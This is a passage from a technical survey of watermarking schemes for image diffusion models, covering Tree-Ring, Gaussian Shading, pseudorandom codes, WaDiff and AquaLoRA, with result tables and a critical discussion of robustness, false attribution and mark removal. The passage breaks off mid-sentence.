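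The solution was to make the message an input. In a scheme that Xiong and colleagues proposed in 2023, a learned module turns the user's message into an array of numbers, the message matrix, which the model mixes into the latent. Cao and colleagues describe the mixing as linear interpolation, a weighted average of the two. The developer fine-tunes the decoder once, after which it can embed any message the matrix contains. *LaWa* uses a similar idea at several scales. The decoder enlarges the latent in steps, and LaWa feeds in the message before each step, so that the message affects both coarse structure and fine detail.

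These designs suit a company that runs the model itself, since the company can set the message for each request. They are less suitable for a published model, because whoever runs the decoder also chooses the message.

### Tree-Ring: a pattern in the starting noise

Tree-Ring requires no training at all. It relies on the owner's ability to run DDIM backwards and estimate a picture's starting noise.

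The program first draws the starting noise x_T and computes its Fourier transform, F(x_T). The transform rewrites the array as a sum of waves, with the broadest waves at the centre. Each coefficient is a complex number that records the strength and position of one wave. The program then replaces the coefficients inside a small circle M around the centre with a secret pattern, the key k*:

F(x_T)_i = k*_i for i in M, and random otherwise

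It transforms the result back into an array of noise and generates the picture as usual. The mark affects the layout of the scene, so the picture differs from the one the unaltered noise would have produced, but a viewer cannot tell that it is marked.

To check a picture, the owner compresses it into a latent and reverses the DDIM steps:

x_(t+1) = sqrt(ābar_(t+1)) x̂_0 + sqrt(1 − ābar_(t+1)) ε̂

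This is the generation formula with the step number going up instead of down. It is only approximate, because ε̂ is the U-Net's prediction at step t, and an exact reversal would need the prediction at step t+1, which is not yet available. Neighbouring steps usually give similar predictions, so the error stays small. The owner seldom knows the original description and uses an empty one. At the end, she measures the average distance between the recovered coefficients and the key:

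d = (1/|M|) Σ_(i in M) |k*_i − F(x'_T)_i|

If d falls below a threshold, she declares the picture marked.

The shape of the key matters because edits to a picture have simple effects on its Fourier transform. For example, rotating a picture rotates its transform, so a pattern of concentric rings, each with a single value, stays the same. Wen and colleagues found that this relationship largely survives the diffusion process, even though the key is in the starting noise and edits are made to the finished picture.

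The experiment compared three keys on Stable Diffusion 2, using 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked pictures in each of five runs. In the table, AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random marked picture above a random unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The true positive rate is measured at a false positive rate of 1% and averaged over unedited pictures and six kinds of edit.

| Key | AUC after a 75° rotation | Average true positive rate | FID (unmarked: 25.29) |
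|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.994 | 0.715 | 26.56 |
| Random values | 0.486 | 0.702 | 25.47 |
| Rings of random values | 0.935 | 0.694 | 25.93 |

Zeros withstand rotation best, but they look least like noise, damage the pictures most and allow only one key. Rings are a compromise and became the standard version. On the same test, a frequency watermark like the one in Stable Diffusion's early code had an average true positive rate of 0.092, and RivaGAN, a learned watermark added after the image is generated, reached 0.448.

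Wen and colleagues also give a way to calculate how likely a match is by chance. For an unmarked picture, they assume that the recovered coefficients y follow a normal distribution, whose variance σ² they estimate from the picture itself. They then compute

η = (1/σ²) Σ_(i in M) |k*_i − y_i|²

Under that assumption, η follows a known distribution, the noncentral chi-squared, and the P-value is the probability of a value at least this small. The false positive rate therefore depends on how closely unmarked pictures fit the assumption, just as Stable Signature's rate depends on how well its coin-toss assumption holds. The test does not work well with the all-zero key, because a marked picture then has coefficients close to zero, which makes the estimated variance tiny and η too large.

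Wen and colleagues left open whether every user could have a separate key. According to *Hidden in the Noise* (2024), work on a follow-up scheme called RingID showed that Tree-Ring has difficulty telling different keys apart, so only a small number are usable, too few for a large service to give every user one. A fixed pattern also shifts the noise away from its normal distribution in the same direction every time, and forgers can try to estimate that shift.

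Lee and Cho point to another flaw in Tree-Ring, whose key breaks a symmetry in the Fourier transform of the starting noise. Because the noise consists of real numbers, coefficients on opposite sides of the transform's centre must mirror each other. When the key breaks this symmetry, transforming back gives complex numbers, and the program has to discard their imaginary parts, along with some of the key. Their variant, HSTR, keeps the symmetry and places the pattern in the middle of the latent, where cropping is less likely to reach it. HSTR detects and identifies pictures far better than Tree-Ring, but the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

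### Gaussian Shading: a message in the signs

*Gaussian Shading* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) puts a message into the starting noise without changing the noise's distribution. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the starting noise has 16,384 numbers, and each is equally likely to be positive or negative. The method uses these signs to carry the message and leaves the sizes of the numbers random.

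The program repeats a 256-bit message 64 times, which gives exactly 16,384 bits. It encrypts them with ChaCha20, a standard cipher whose output looks like random bits to anyone without the key. For each encrypted bit b, it then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

z = Φ^(−1)((u + b) / 2)

Φ^(−1) turns a probability into the corresponding value of the standard normal distribution. If b is 0, the fraction lies below one half and z is negative; otherwise z is positive. For example, u = 0.5 gives a z of −0.67 or +0.67. Since b is 0 or 1 equally often, the fraction is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so z follows the same normal distribution as ordinary starting noise.

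To read the message, the owner runs the model backwards to estimate the starting noise, decrypts the signs of its values and takes the majority value among the 64 copies of each bit. Even if only 65% of the signs come back correctly, the majority is right about 99% of the time, provided the errors are independent. Longer messages leave room for fewer copies, and Yang and colleagues measured the effect.

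| Message length | Copies of each bit | Bit accuracy, unedited | Bit accuracy, nine edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 256 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 256 bits | 64 | 0.9999 | 0.972 |
| 1,024 bits | 16 | 0.9985 | 0.877 |
| 4,096 bits | 4 | 0.941 | 0.730 |

With 256 bits and a false positive rate of one in a million, the detector found over 99% of the edited pictures. Tree-Ring found about 90% of them and Stable Signature 50%. To test tracing, Yang and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures for 1,000 users and searched for each picture's user among a million. They traced almost all pictures correctly after most edits, and 95.5% after the hardest, a strong change in brightness.

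They also prove that the mark does no harm to the pictures, in the sense that no efficient test can tell a marked picture from an unmarked one if ChaCha20 is secure. Anyone with such a test could use a string of bits to set the signs of the noise, generate a picture and apply the test to distinguish ChaCha20's output from truly random bits. Cryptographers believe no efficient program can do this.

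The proof covers one picture at a time. If the provider reuses a key and message, the encrypted bits and all 16,384 signs are the same. Each picture still looks normal, but they resemble one another more than they should. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) tested this in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* by asking for 100 pictures of a red rose breaking through ice, and found the flower in the same place every time. Over ten descriptions, the average LPIPS distance between pictures with the same description fell from 0.757 to 0.650.

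Yang and colleagues found that Gaussian Shading had no effect on FID, but Gunn and colleagues report that the public code appears to draw a new key for every picture, which hides the problem. When they used one key for all pictures, they measured an FID of 69.9 on one set of descriptions, against 63.5 for unmarked pictures. However, FID is not a dependable measure of this harm. In the tests for *GaussMarker*, Gaussian Shading had a slightly better average FID than no watermark.

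### Pseudorandom codes: hiding the mark across many pictures

A provider could avoid the repetition by encrypting each message differently, but the detector would then need to know which encryption each picture used. Christ and Gunn had already devised a solution in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024), where they proposed replacing a generator's random choices with strings from a special code. Any number of these strings together look random to anyone without the key, but a detector with the key recognises each one, even after some of its bits have changed.

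Gunn and colleagues applied the idea to pictures. Their key contains about 16,000 secret checks, each involving three positions in the starting noise. For every picture, the program makes a new random string in which the three bits in each check have an even sum. It then flips about 2% of the bits at random and combines the result with a secret random string, the pad. The final bits set the signs of the noise values, as in Gaussian Shading, and the sizes stay random.

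The detector runs the model backwards, removes the pad and counts how many checks hold. In an unmarked picture, about half of them do. If 20% of the signs in a marked picture come back wrong, and the errors are independent, each check holds with probability

(1 + 0.6³) / 2 ≈ 0.61

That gives about 9,700 satisfied checks, whereas chance would give 8,000, with a typical variation of only 63. The actual detector does better by giving more weight to numbers in the noise that are far from zero, because their signs are less likely to flip.

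The pseudorandom code tolerates fewer errors than Gaussian Shading because one wrong sign can make a whole check fail. At an error rate of 40%, the expected number of satisfied checks is 8,064, which is indistinguishable from chance, while Gaussian Shading's vote among 64 copies would still get about 93% of the bits right. The same weakness appeared in the *GaussMarker* experiments, where, after a change in brightness, the detector found 99.8% of the pictures marked with Gaussian Shading but only 60.6% of those marked with the pseudorandom code.

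In return, the code offers a much broader guarantee. Let A be any efficient program that may request as many pictures as it likes and then guesses whether the generator adds a mark. Gunn and colleagues prove that

|Pr[A guesses "marked" with the mark] − Pr[A guesses "marked" without it]| ≤ O(n^(−c))

for every c > 0, where n is the number of values in the starting noise. The advantage of any such program therefore shrinks faster than any fixed power of n. This covers quality as well. If the mark reduced variety or worsened FID by a measurable amount, that measurement would itself be a way to detect it.

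The guarantee depends on the assumption that large cases of a problem called learning parity with noise are very hard to solve. The task is to recover hidden bits from many sums of them, when each sum records only whether the total is odd or even and a small share of the sums are wrong. Cryptographers believe the assumption holds. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) still cites it as a basis for such codes.

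The theorem also describes only what happens as n grows, so it guarantees little for a real model with 16,384 values. Gunn and colleagues describe an attack on the settings used in most of their experiments that takes about n² steps, or 270 million, which is easy for a computer. Checks with seven positions would be safer, but then the detector works reliably only on unedited pictures. The researchers therefore advise against using their scheme where secrecy is critical. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, likewise conclude that security at practical sizes is weaker than promised.

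The pseudorandom code is still much harder to detect than earlier watermarks. Gunn and colleagues trained a standard recognition network on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures. On new pictures, it detected every other watermark they tried, including Tree-Ring, Stable Signature and Gaussian Shading, but did no better than guessing on the pseudorandom code. Pictures marked with the code had an FID of 63.7, close to the 63.5 of unmarked pictures.

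A second theorem limits false alarms. The provider chooses a false positive rate F, and for any picture made without knowledge of the key, the chance of a false alarm is at most F, averaged over the random choice of key. This holds whatever unmarked pictures look like, because the random pad makes their signs behave like coin tosses.

The code can also carry a message. Gunn and colleagues used 512-bit messages in their main tests and could read up to about 2,500 bits from unedited pictures. *Gaussian Shading++* (2025) combines the two approaches by using a pseudorandom code to carry a 32-bit seed. Changing the seed can vary the encryption of the main message from picture to picture, which removes the repetition in the original Gaussian Shading.

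Neither paper proves that the mark survives edits to the picture. Whether it does depends on how well the reversed diffusion process recovers the signs, which can only be determined by experiment.

### Two comparisons with different winners

In 2026, Lee and Cho compared results for many of these schemes. Detection is the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, averaged over unedited pictures and a common set of attacks. The last column gives the change in FID, measured on 1,000 pictures.

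| Scheme | Candidates for identification | Detection | Identification | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 2,048 patterns | 0.699 | 0.125 | +1.18 |
| RingID | 2,048 patterns | 0.999 | 0.977 | +2.05 |
| HSTR | 2,048 patterns | 0.993 | 0.946 | −0.10 |
| Stable Signature | 1,000,000 messages | 0.819 | 0.489 | −0.24 |
| Gaussian Shading | 1,000,000 messages | 1.000 | 0.999 | −0.32 |

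The identification scores come from tests of unequal difficulty. For the three schemes that use patterns, the test picks the nearest of 2,048 candidates without checking whether the picture carries a mark. For Gaussian Shading and Stable Signature, which carry messages, there are a million candidates, and the match must also pass a threshold. Gaussian Shading therefore beat Tree-Ring on a harder task. The gap between HSTR and Stable Signature is more difficult to interpret, because HSTR had the easier task.

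Lee and Cho decline to draw a universal ranking from these figures. Their three case studies use different protocols, and they argue that a mark's weakness depends on what it protects, how it fits into the system, what the attacker can access and what counts as success. They designed HSTR and took most of the figures from their own earlier work, so an independent test would be useful.

*GaussMarker* shows how much the choice of edits matters. Its comparison used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the same 1% false positive rate, but included a 75° rotation and a severe crop followed by rescaling.

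| Scheme | JPEG | Rotation | Crop and rescale | Average, unedited and eight edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature | 0.926 | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.956 |
| Tree-Ring | 0.998 | 0.548 | 0.048 | 0.823 |
| Gaussian Shading | 0.999 | 0.018 | 0.081 | 0.788 |
| Pseudorandom code | 0.926 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.638 |

Here Stable Signature performs best, and Gaussian Shading does worse than Tree-Ring because of misalignment, a long-standing problem for frequency watermarks. Rotating a picture roughly rotates the signs in the recovered noise, so the detector decrypts each sign with a bit meant for another position. According to *GaussMarker*, a rotation of only 3° reduces Gaussian Shading's detection accuracy from 100% to 64%. The signal is still present, and GaussMarker recovers much of it with a network that learns to undo rotation and cropping.

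A provider choosing between the schemes also has to consider how long detection takes. Lee and Cho report that detectors that run the model backwards take 4.11 seconds per picture, while their own scheme, which puts the mark in the finished latent, takes 0.05 seconds.

### When the user holds the weights

The schemes that mark the starting noise all need a provider who controls how generation begins. Yang and colleagues assume that the provider keeps the weights and code private, and *GaussMarker* states that its method does not support publishing a model's weights. A user who has the weights can draw ordinary random noise and get unmarked pictures of the same quality. Lee and Cho note that robustness tests do not cover this case, because the user skips the step that adds the mark rather than attacking an existing one.

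Stable Signature puts its mark only in the decoder's weights. The U-Net still produces an ordinary latent, and any decoder made for the same kind of latent can turn it into a picture. Fernandez and colleagues built the marked decoder from a public autoencoder that open-source models also use, so a user can download the unmarked original and swap it in. Retraining the marked decoder can also erase the message.

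Replacing the U-Net is much harder than replacing the decoder, since the U-Net holds most of what the model has learned about making pictures. Fernandez and colleagues cite an estimate of about $600,000 for the computing used to train Stable Diffusion. WaDiff and AquaLoRA, both from 2024, therefore put the mark in the U-Net.

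## WaDiff, March 2024: the user's identity as an input to the model

WaDiff is a watermark for a company that serves one image generator to many registered users. In *A Watermark-Conditioned Diffusion Model for IP Protection*, Min, Li and colleagues (2024) assume that the company keeps the model's design and weights secret, so users can only send requests and receive pictures. The company gives each user a 48-bit message when they register. When a user requests a picture, the company's program feeds their message to the U-Net during the second half of denoising, and the finished picture carries it. If the picture turns up elsewhere, perhaps shrunk or compressed, a detector reads the message and finds the user whose message matches it best.

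With Stable Signature, the company would need a separate decoder for every user. WaDiff is trained once, and each new user then needs only a new message. It also works with generators that denoise pixels directly and so have no VAE decoder to mark.

### Training the detector first

Like Stable Signature, WaDiff starts with an encoder and a decoder trained together on ordinary pictures, in this case with the StegaStamp design. Writing δ for the pattern that the encoder adds to a picture x, f for a random edit, D for the decoder and w for the message, training reduces

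L = L_BCE(D(f(x + δ)), w) + γ ‖δ‖_2

L_BCE is the same penalty for wrong bits that Stable Signature uses, and γ, set to 20, controls how visible the pattern may be. The edits are blurring, colour changes, added noise and JPEG compression, but not cropping or rotation.

After 300 passes through 5,000 pictures, Min and colleagues discard the encoder and freeze the decoder D. They also tried updating the decoder and the diffusion model together, but this worked less well.

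### Feeding the message to the U-Net

A U-Net normally receives the noisy latent x_t as a stack of channels, which for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels in Stable Diffusion means four grids of 64 by 64 numbers. WaDiff passes the user's message w_i through a linear layer, the projector P, which turns the 48 bits into extra grids of the same size. The program then stacks the two:

v_(t,i) = [x_t, P(w_i)]

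The U-Net needs a wider first layer to accept the extra channels. That layer is a convolution, a linear operation, so its output is its response to the latent plus its response to the message. The message therefore adds the same pattern to the first layer's output whatever the picture shows. The later, nonlinear layers turn this pattern into changes that depend on the picture.

Training updates only the projector and the U-Net's first input block. In tests on an ImageNet model, Min and colleagues could trace pictures about as well this way as when they trained larger parts of the network, and training took less time and memory. Training the whole network made the pictures worse.

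For Stable Diffusion, WaDiff trains on 5,000 captioned pictures for 40 passes, or 200,000 picture presentations. Stable Signature needs 400 presentations to mark a decoder. By that crude count, training WaDiff once takes as much computation as marking 500 decoders, and probably more, because each presentation also involves the U-Net. A small service might therefore prefer a separate decoder for each user, but a service with a million accounts clearly would not.

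### Reading a picture that does not exist yet

The decoder D takes finished pictures as input, but a diffusion model is trained on single denoising steps. Running all 50 steps of generation for every training example, and working out how each weight affected the result, would take a great deal of computation. Min and colleagues instead estimate the finished latent, x̂_0, directly from step t, as DDIM also does at each step. They calculate it from ε̂, the U-Net's noise prediction when its input includes the message. The VAE decoder turns the estimate into pixels, D extracts the message from them, and training adjusts the U-Net's first block and the projector to reduce errors in the extracted bits.

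The quality of the estimate depends heavily on t. If ε is the noise that training actually added to the latent x_0, the estimate is wrong by

x̂_0 − x_0 = [sqrt(1 − ābar_t) / sqrt(ābar_t)] (ε − ε̂)

The fraction in brackets multiplies any error in the noise prediction. It is 1.7 when ābar_t is 0.25 and 9.9 when ābar_t is 0.01. With Stable Diffusion's usual settings, it is about 1.6 at step 500 and about 15 at step 1,000, where the latent is almost pure noise.

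At very noisy steps, D would thus be reading a badly distorted picture, and its errors would poorly predict whether the finished picture will carry the message. The researchers therefore use the message only at steps up to a limit τ, which is 500 out of 1,000 for Stable Diffusion and 400 for the ImageNet model. These steps come last because generation starts at the noisiest step and counts down.

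At the earlier, noisier steps, the U-Net receives a null message that belongs to no user. If two users submit the same description and the program starts both images from the same noise, their latents are identical for the first 25 of 50 steps. Much of the scene's layout is settled by then, so the two pictures are nearly the same.

Other researchers have also found that timing matters. Devulapally, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Text Encoder Can Be An Object-Level Watermarking Controller*, trained an artificial word that adds a watermark when it appears in a description. Training it at very noisy steps harmed the pictures, and training it at steps with hardly any noise lowered bit accuracy. Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CLaW*, left the generator unchanged and added a message pattern to the latent during the last 10% of steps. Without the restriction to late steps, bit accuracy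 on unedited pictures fell from 99% to 56%, because the remaining denoising steps alter whatever an earlier step added. WaDiff is less prone to this problem because it supplies the message again at every step from τ to the end.

### The full objective

WaDiff has to write the message without otherwise changing the model's behaviour. For the second goal, Min and colleagues keep a copy of the original U-Net and add a consistency loss, L_c, the mean squared difference between the noise predictions of the two networks. The complete objective is

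min over θ_head of E_(x,i,t) { 1[t ≤ τ] · ( L_c(ε_θ(v_(t,i)), ε_orig(x_t)) + η L_m(D(x̂_0), w_i) ) + 1[t > τ] · L_c(ε_θ(v_(t,null)), ε_orig(x_t)) }

θ_head stands for the weights of the projector and the first input block, and E is the average over training pictures, users and steps. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. L_m is the message loss, which penalises wrong bits.

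When t is above τ, only the last term applies, and the network learns to imitate the original model when given the null message. When t is at or below τ, the two losses conflict, since a network that predicted the same noise as the original would leave no message. The factor η, set to 0.05 for Stable Diffusion and 0.25 for the ImageNet model, balances them. For the ImageNet model, the researchers also changed the consistency loss to compare the two one-step estimates through a recognition network, because this gave better pictures than comparing noise predictions.

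On the ImageNet model, a larger η improved tracing but raised FID. A larger τ also improved tracing, because the message then enters at more steps, but pictures with different messages became less alike. The size of these trade-offs is hard to judge because the published curves rescale SSIM and FID to run from 0 to 1, which makes small and large changes look the same.

### Tracing among a million users

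Min and colleagues tested WaDiff on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The ImageNet model makes pictures of 256 by 256 pixels without a text description or a VAE. For each test they created a pool of 10,000, 100,000 or a million users, picked 1,000 of them at random and generated five pictures for each user picked. The results below are for Stable Diffusion. DwtDct is a frequency watermark of the kind found in Stable Diffusion's early public code.

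| Scheme | Tracing, 10,000 users | Tracing, 1,000,000 users | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DwtDct | 76.30% | 72.90% | −0.36 |
| StegaStamp | 99.98% | 99.96% | +0.27 |
| Tree-Ring, ring-shaped keys | 0.00% | 0.00% | +0.77 |
| WaDiff | 98.20% | 93.44% | +0.41 |

WaDiff did better on the ImageNet model, where its tracing accuracy among a million users was 98.78% and FID rose by only 0.08. StegaStamp was still more accurate, at 99.98%.

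Tree-Ring scored zero even though it is very good at showing that a picture is marked. Min and colleagues suggest that the reversed diffusion process recovers the starting noise too imprecisely to separate many similar patterns. Ci, Yang and colleagues (2024) found another cause in *Rethinking Tree-Ring Watermarking for Enhanced Multi-Key Identification*. Much of Tree-Ring's robustness comes from an accidental shift in the distribution of the noise, which helps to separate marked pictures from unmarked ones but not one key from another.

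Even so, zero looks too low. Lee and Cho measured 12.5% among 2,048 patterns, so one would expect a few per cent among 10,000. Tree-Ring's designers had given no settings for many users, so Min and colleagues had to extend the method themselves. Their result confirms that Tree-Ring is unsuitable for tracing, but it is a poor measure of how much better WaDiff performs.

They left Stable Signature out of the comparison, partly because its designers had a different setting in mind, in which the developer distributes models.

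Most of the image-generation settings that users of a real service can choose made little difference to WaDiff. Tracing accuracy among a million users was 93.26% and 92.40% with two other sampling procedures. The guidance scale, which controls how closely a picture follows its description, mattered somewhat more: accuracy was 93.44% at the default of 7.5, 90.40% at 5 and 89.28% at 20. Generating in 10 steps instead of 50 raised tracing accuracy by an average of 2.3 points on Stable Diffusion. Min and colleagues suspect that using fewer steps leaves flaws that help conceal the message, so part of that gain may come at the expense of image quality.

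### After ordinary edits

Edits had little effect on detection. On Stable Diffusion, the AUC stayed at 0.997 or higher after each edit. Tracing accuracy fell more, especially with a million candidates.

| Edit | Tracing, 10,000 users | Tracing, 1,000,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing to 30–80% of each dimension | 97.02% | 89.46% |
| Blurring | 97.14% | 87.40% |
| Saturation, contrast or sharpness | 96.00% | 82.14% |
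| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 93.48% | 80.30% |
| Random noise | 88.52% | 72.50% |
| Resizing, JPEG and colour change together | 93.02% | 78.04% |

The ImageNet model gave similar averages, with 84% among a million users compared with 82% for Stable Diffusion. These are respectable figures for a 48-bit message, but resizing was the only edit in the test that D had not been trained on. The test also left out cropping and rotation, which defeat several other watermarks. WaDiff might survive them, since D reads the message directly from the picture without recovering the starting noise. But learned decoders cope mainly with the kinds of edits used in their training, and D was not trained on cropping or rotation.

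### Regeneration and a weakened rival

Min and colleagues also tried two deliberate attacks. In the first, a form of regeneration, they added noise to marked pictures over 20 diffusion steps and then used a diffusion model to remove the noise. In the second, an attacker trains a watermark encoder of the same design on different data and uses it to write a random message over the original one.

| Attack and scheme | 10,000 users | 100,000 users | 1,000,000 users |
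|---|---|---|---|
| Regeneration, WaDiff | 77.50% | 63.34% | 49.42% |
| Regeneration, StegaStamp | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Second message, WaDiff | 97.96% | 95.66% | 91.48% |
| Second message, StegaStamp | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The researchers attribute the difference to WaDiff building the message into the generation process. That may be part of the reason, but the comparison was probably unfair to StegaStamp. They had retrained it with 48 bits and a different picture-quality loss, and their description of the baseline mentions no simulated edits during training. StegaStamp's designers had found that it is fragile without them. WaDiff's decoder, meanwhile, had been trained on noise, blur and compression. The stage at which the mark is added may therefore have mattered much less than this difference in training.

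For another comparison, Min and colleagues trained a robust StegaStamp, using simulated edits and three times as many passes. It traced edited pictures slightly better than WaDiff, but they report that people could easily see its marks. They do not report how well this version withstood the two attacks.

The result for the second message is also not very surprising, because each training run of a learned watermark tends to produce its own hidden pattern, as Zhu and colleagues found with HiDDeN. A watermark from an encoder trained on other data therefore has little effect on WaDiff's decoder. StegaStamp's collapse is odd, and again suggests a fragile baseline.

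Under a 20-step regeneration attack, WaDiff's accuracy in tracing images among a million users fell from 93% to 49%. If those 20 steps are part of the usual schedule of 1,000, the attack added only a little noise, and a more determined attacker could add far more.

### What the SSIM score compares

WaDiff's reported SSIM of 0.999 on Stable Diffusion measures the similarity between pictures marked with different messages, not between marked and unmarked pictures. Min and colleagues took 200 arrays of starting noise, generated five pictures from each with five different messages, and compared the five with one another. The high score means that changing the user hardly changes the picture. Tree-Ring scored 0.575 with ring-shaped keys, because a different key leads to a different scene.

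This is useful to a company that wants to treat its users alike, but it does not show how far the marked model has moved from the original. If the retrained model turned every dog into the same cat, all five pictures would show that cat and the SSIM would still be close to 1. The null message makes this possible because the first half of generation is the same for every user, whether or not it matches the original model.

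The evidence on that question is the change in FID and some side-by-side examples, in which the researchers see only slight differences. FID rose by only 0.41, but it cannot detect a change in layout that leaves the pictures equally realistic. *WMAdapter* (2024), which presents a rival scheme, claims that WaDiff does change the layout. A simple, direct test would be to generate pictures with and without WaDiff from the same starting noise and report PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS for each pair.

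Only the projector and the first block differ from the original model, so a company could also run the original first block until step τ and then switch to the marked one. The first half of generation would then match the original exactly.

### When the best match is the wrong person

WaDiff uses different rules for detection and tracing. It detects a watermark when the share of matching bits exceeds a threshold. To trace a picture, it names the user with the most matching bits, however few there are. The tracing test used only watermarked pictures, so it did not cover ordinary photographs or pictures from another company's generator, which this rule would also attribute to a user.

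If the bits read from an unmarked picture are as random as coin tosses, the closest of a million random messages typically matches them in 40 of 48 places. An investigator could easily mistake that for a damaged watermark.

Marked pictures can also lead to false accusations. At 93.44% accuracy, the program assigns 328 of 5,000 unedited pictures to the wrong person, and after regeneration, about half. Stable Signature's detector, which had the option of reporting no match, never matched a picture to the wrong user in its tracing test.

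The standard remedy is to find the best match and reject it if it falls below a threshold. *Gaussian Shading++* describes this procedure, as does *Towards Effective User Attribution for Latent Diffusion Models via Watermark-Informed Blending* (2024), which defines the false positive rate over all users together. Song and colleagues tested the procedure with 48-bit messages and a million users. They used 6,000 unmarked pictures, some photographs and some generated, and averaged the results over five runs.

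| Matches required | Unmarked pictures blamed on a user | Rate predicted by coin tosses | Marked pictures traced correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 of 48 | 0.05% | 0.076% | 98.5% |
| 45 of 48 | 0.01% | 0.007% | 97.3% |

The measured rates come from only a handful of false matches, but they are close to the prediction. Even the lower rate would mean 100 false accusations per million unmarked pictures the company checks.

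These figures are for CLaW, a later scheme on a newer model. For WaDiff, the detection results show roughly how many pictures a tracing threshold would miss. Min and colleagues counted how many unedited, marked pictures from Stable Diffusion passed at several thresholds. At 0.75, 97.8% passed, and at 0.85, which requires 41 matches, 89.8% did. A tracing rule that required 44 matches would therefore identify fewer than 89.8% of the pictures, and one that kept false accusations below one in a million, which takes 47 matches, would identify fewer still. The headline figure of 93.44% applies only if the company names someone for every picture.

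The detection thresholds are too low for a large service. A threshold of 0.75 requires more than 36 matching bits, which an unmarked picture reaches by chance about once in 9,000 comparisons with a single message. Compared with the messages of a million users, it would match about 111 of them. Yet Min and colleagues report that, to three decimal places, every picture flagged at this threshold was marked. They must have compared each picture with only one message, which is much easier than checking an upload whose maker is unknown.

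At the lowest threshold tested, 0.65, WaDiff's figures imply that about 1.8% of unmarked pictures set off a false alarm. Random bits would give 1.5%, so the decoder's bits do not seem badly biased. However, the unmarked pictures all came from the original version of the same generator, and photographs might behave differently.

Message length raises a similar issue. On the ImageNet model, halving the message to 24 bits lowered tracing accuracy among a million users by only about four points, which Min and colleagues present as a sign of robustness. But there are only 16.8 million 24-bit strings, and a million users would take up 6% of them, so about one unmarked picture in 17 would match some user perfectly, whatever the threshold.

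### Few later tests

Independent measurements of WaDiff are hard to find. *WMAdapter* compares tracing accuracy under the same rules but repeats the figures published by Min and colleagues. Song and colleagues describe WaDiff but do not include it in their experiments. One reason may be that the code instructions published with *A Watermark-Conditioned Diffusion Model for IP Protection* cover only the ImageNet model and include a note that the version for Stable Diffusion "is not finished yet". Anyone checking the main results would have had to rebuild that part.

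For now, the tracing figures for unedited pictures seem plausible, since they held up across several samplers and two quite different generators. The comparisons with StegaStamp and Tree-Ring deserve less confidence, because Min and colleagues had to adapt both methods.

### If the weights leak

StegaStamp traces unedited pictures better than WaDiff and has about the same effect on FID, so a company needs another reason to choose WaDiff. Min and colleagues argue against comparing the two directly because they face different threats. Anyone who obtains a leaked model can skip a separate marking program such as StegaStamp. WaDiff adds the mark during generation, and they think it would be difficult to attack even with white-box access.

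They ran no experiment to support this claim. The claim also falls outside their own setting, where the weights stay hidden and users can skip neither StegaStamp nor WaDiff. Apart from the attack results, which rely on a doubtful baseline, most of the case for WaDiff over StegaStamp therefore depends on this untested claim.

WaDiff may not identify someone who steals the model, because whoever runs the model chooses the message it receives as input. A thief could enter a new random string for every picture, so that none of them pointed to her account or could be linked to the others. Under the best-match rule, each would point to an innocent user instead. If she had the list of users' messages, she could choose whom to incriminate. She could also enter the null message at every step, but training never covered that case at low-noise steps, so it is uncertain how the picture would look or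 what the decoder would read.

If the company built its service on a public model, the thief can remove the mark more easily by replacing the first input block with the original from the public release of Stable Diffusion. WaDiff leaves all other weights unchanged, so this restores the unmarked model exactly, without any training. The expense of training a U-Net, which made it look like a safer place for a mark than the VAE decoder, therefore gives no protection in this case.

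A company with a private base model would be safer, because the thief would have no original block to put back. The thief could still enter random messages or try to retrain the model. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) showed in *When There Is No Decoder*, using other watermarks, that an attacker with a generator's weights can retrain it towards an unrelated message without access to the real detector.

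Anyone running a model from its published weights can change the identity input, so a watermark for such a model cannot depend on it. AquaLoRA, released two months after WaDiff, instead merges the watermark message into the U-Net's weights.

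## AquaLoRA, May 2024: a mark merged into the weights of a shared model

Creators on Civitai, a website for sharing image generators, train Stable Diffusion further on a style or a character and publish the result. Anyone who downloads the file can pass it on or sell its pictures without permission. In *AquaLoRA*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues designed a 48-bit watermark for such models. The creator, or a platform acting for her, merges it into the U-Net's weights before release. A private detector can then read the watermark from the pictures the model makes.

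AquaLoRA marks the U-Net because it holds most of what a creator adds to a model. In the paper's tests, replacing a model's VAE decoder with each of four others hardly changed the pictures, with a DreamSim distance of 0.013 to 0.033 from the originals. Someone can therefore remove a mark in the decoder by swapping the decoder, with almost no effect on the pictures. A customised U-Net exists only in the creator's file, so a thief has no unmarked version to replace it with.

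As with WaDiff, this protection disappears if the unmarked model is public. Feng and colleagues ran many of their tests on plain Stable Diffusion 1.5, which anyone can download. Those tests measure how well the message survives in pictures, but they give little evidence of how hard it is to remove.

### One pattern for every picture

Training has two stages. In the first, an encoder and a detector learn to hide and read messages in ordinary pictures, as in Stable Signature, but here the encoder receives only the message. It turns the 48 bits m into a pattern δ with the same shape as a latent, four grids of 64 by 64 numbers. The program adds this pattern to the latent of a picture:

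δ = E_s(m)

I_w = D_v(E_v(I_o) + δ)

I_o is the original picture and I_w is the marked one. E_s is the message encoder, and E_v and D_v are the encoder and decoder of the VAE. Every picture with the same message gets the same δ.

Because the pattern is fixed, it also appears in smooth areas, where people might notice it. Feng and colleagues accepted this because the U-Net has to learn the pattern in the second stage, and earlier work had found that diffusion models learn a mark more easily when it varies less between pictures. They put the pattern in the latent because the VAE's encoder tends to damage marks made in pixels, and the U-Net can't learn a mark that doesn't survive encoding. Attackers can also try to estimate a fixed pattern by averaging many pictures.

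The first stage reduces

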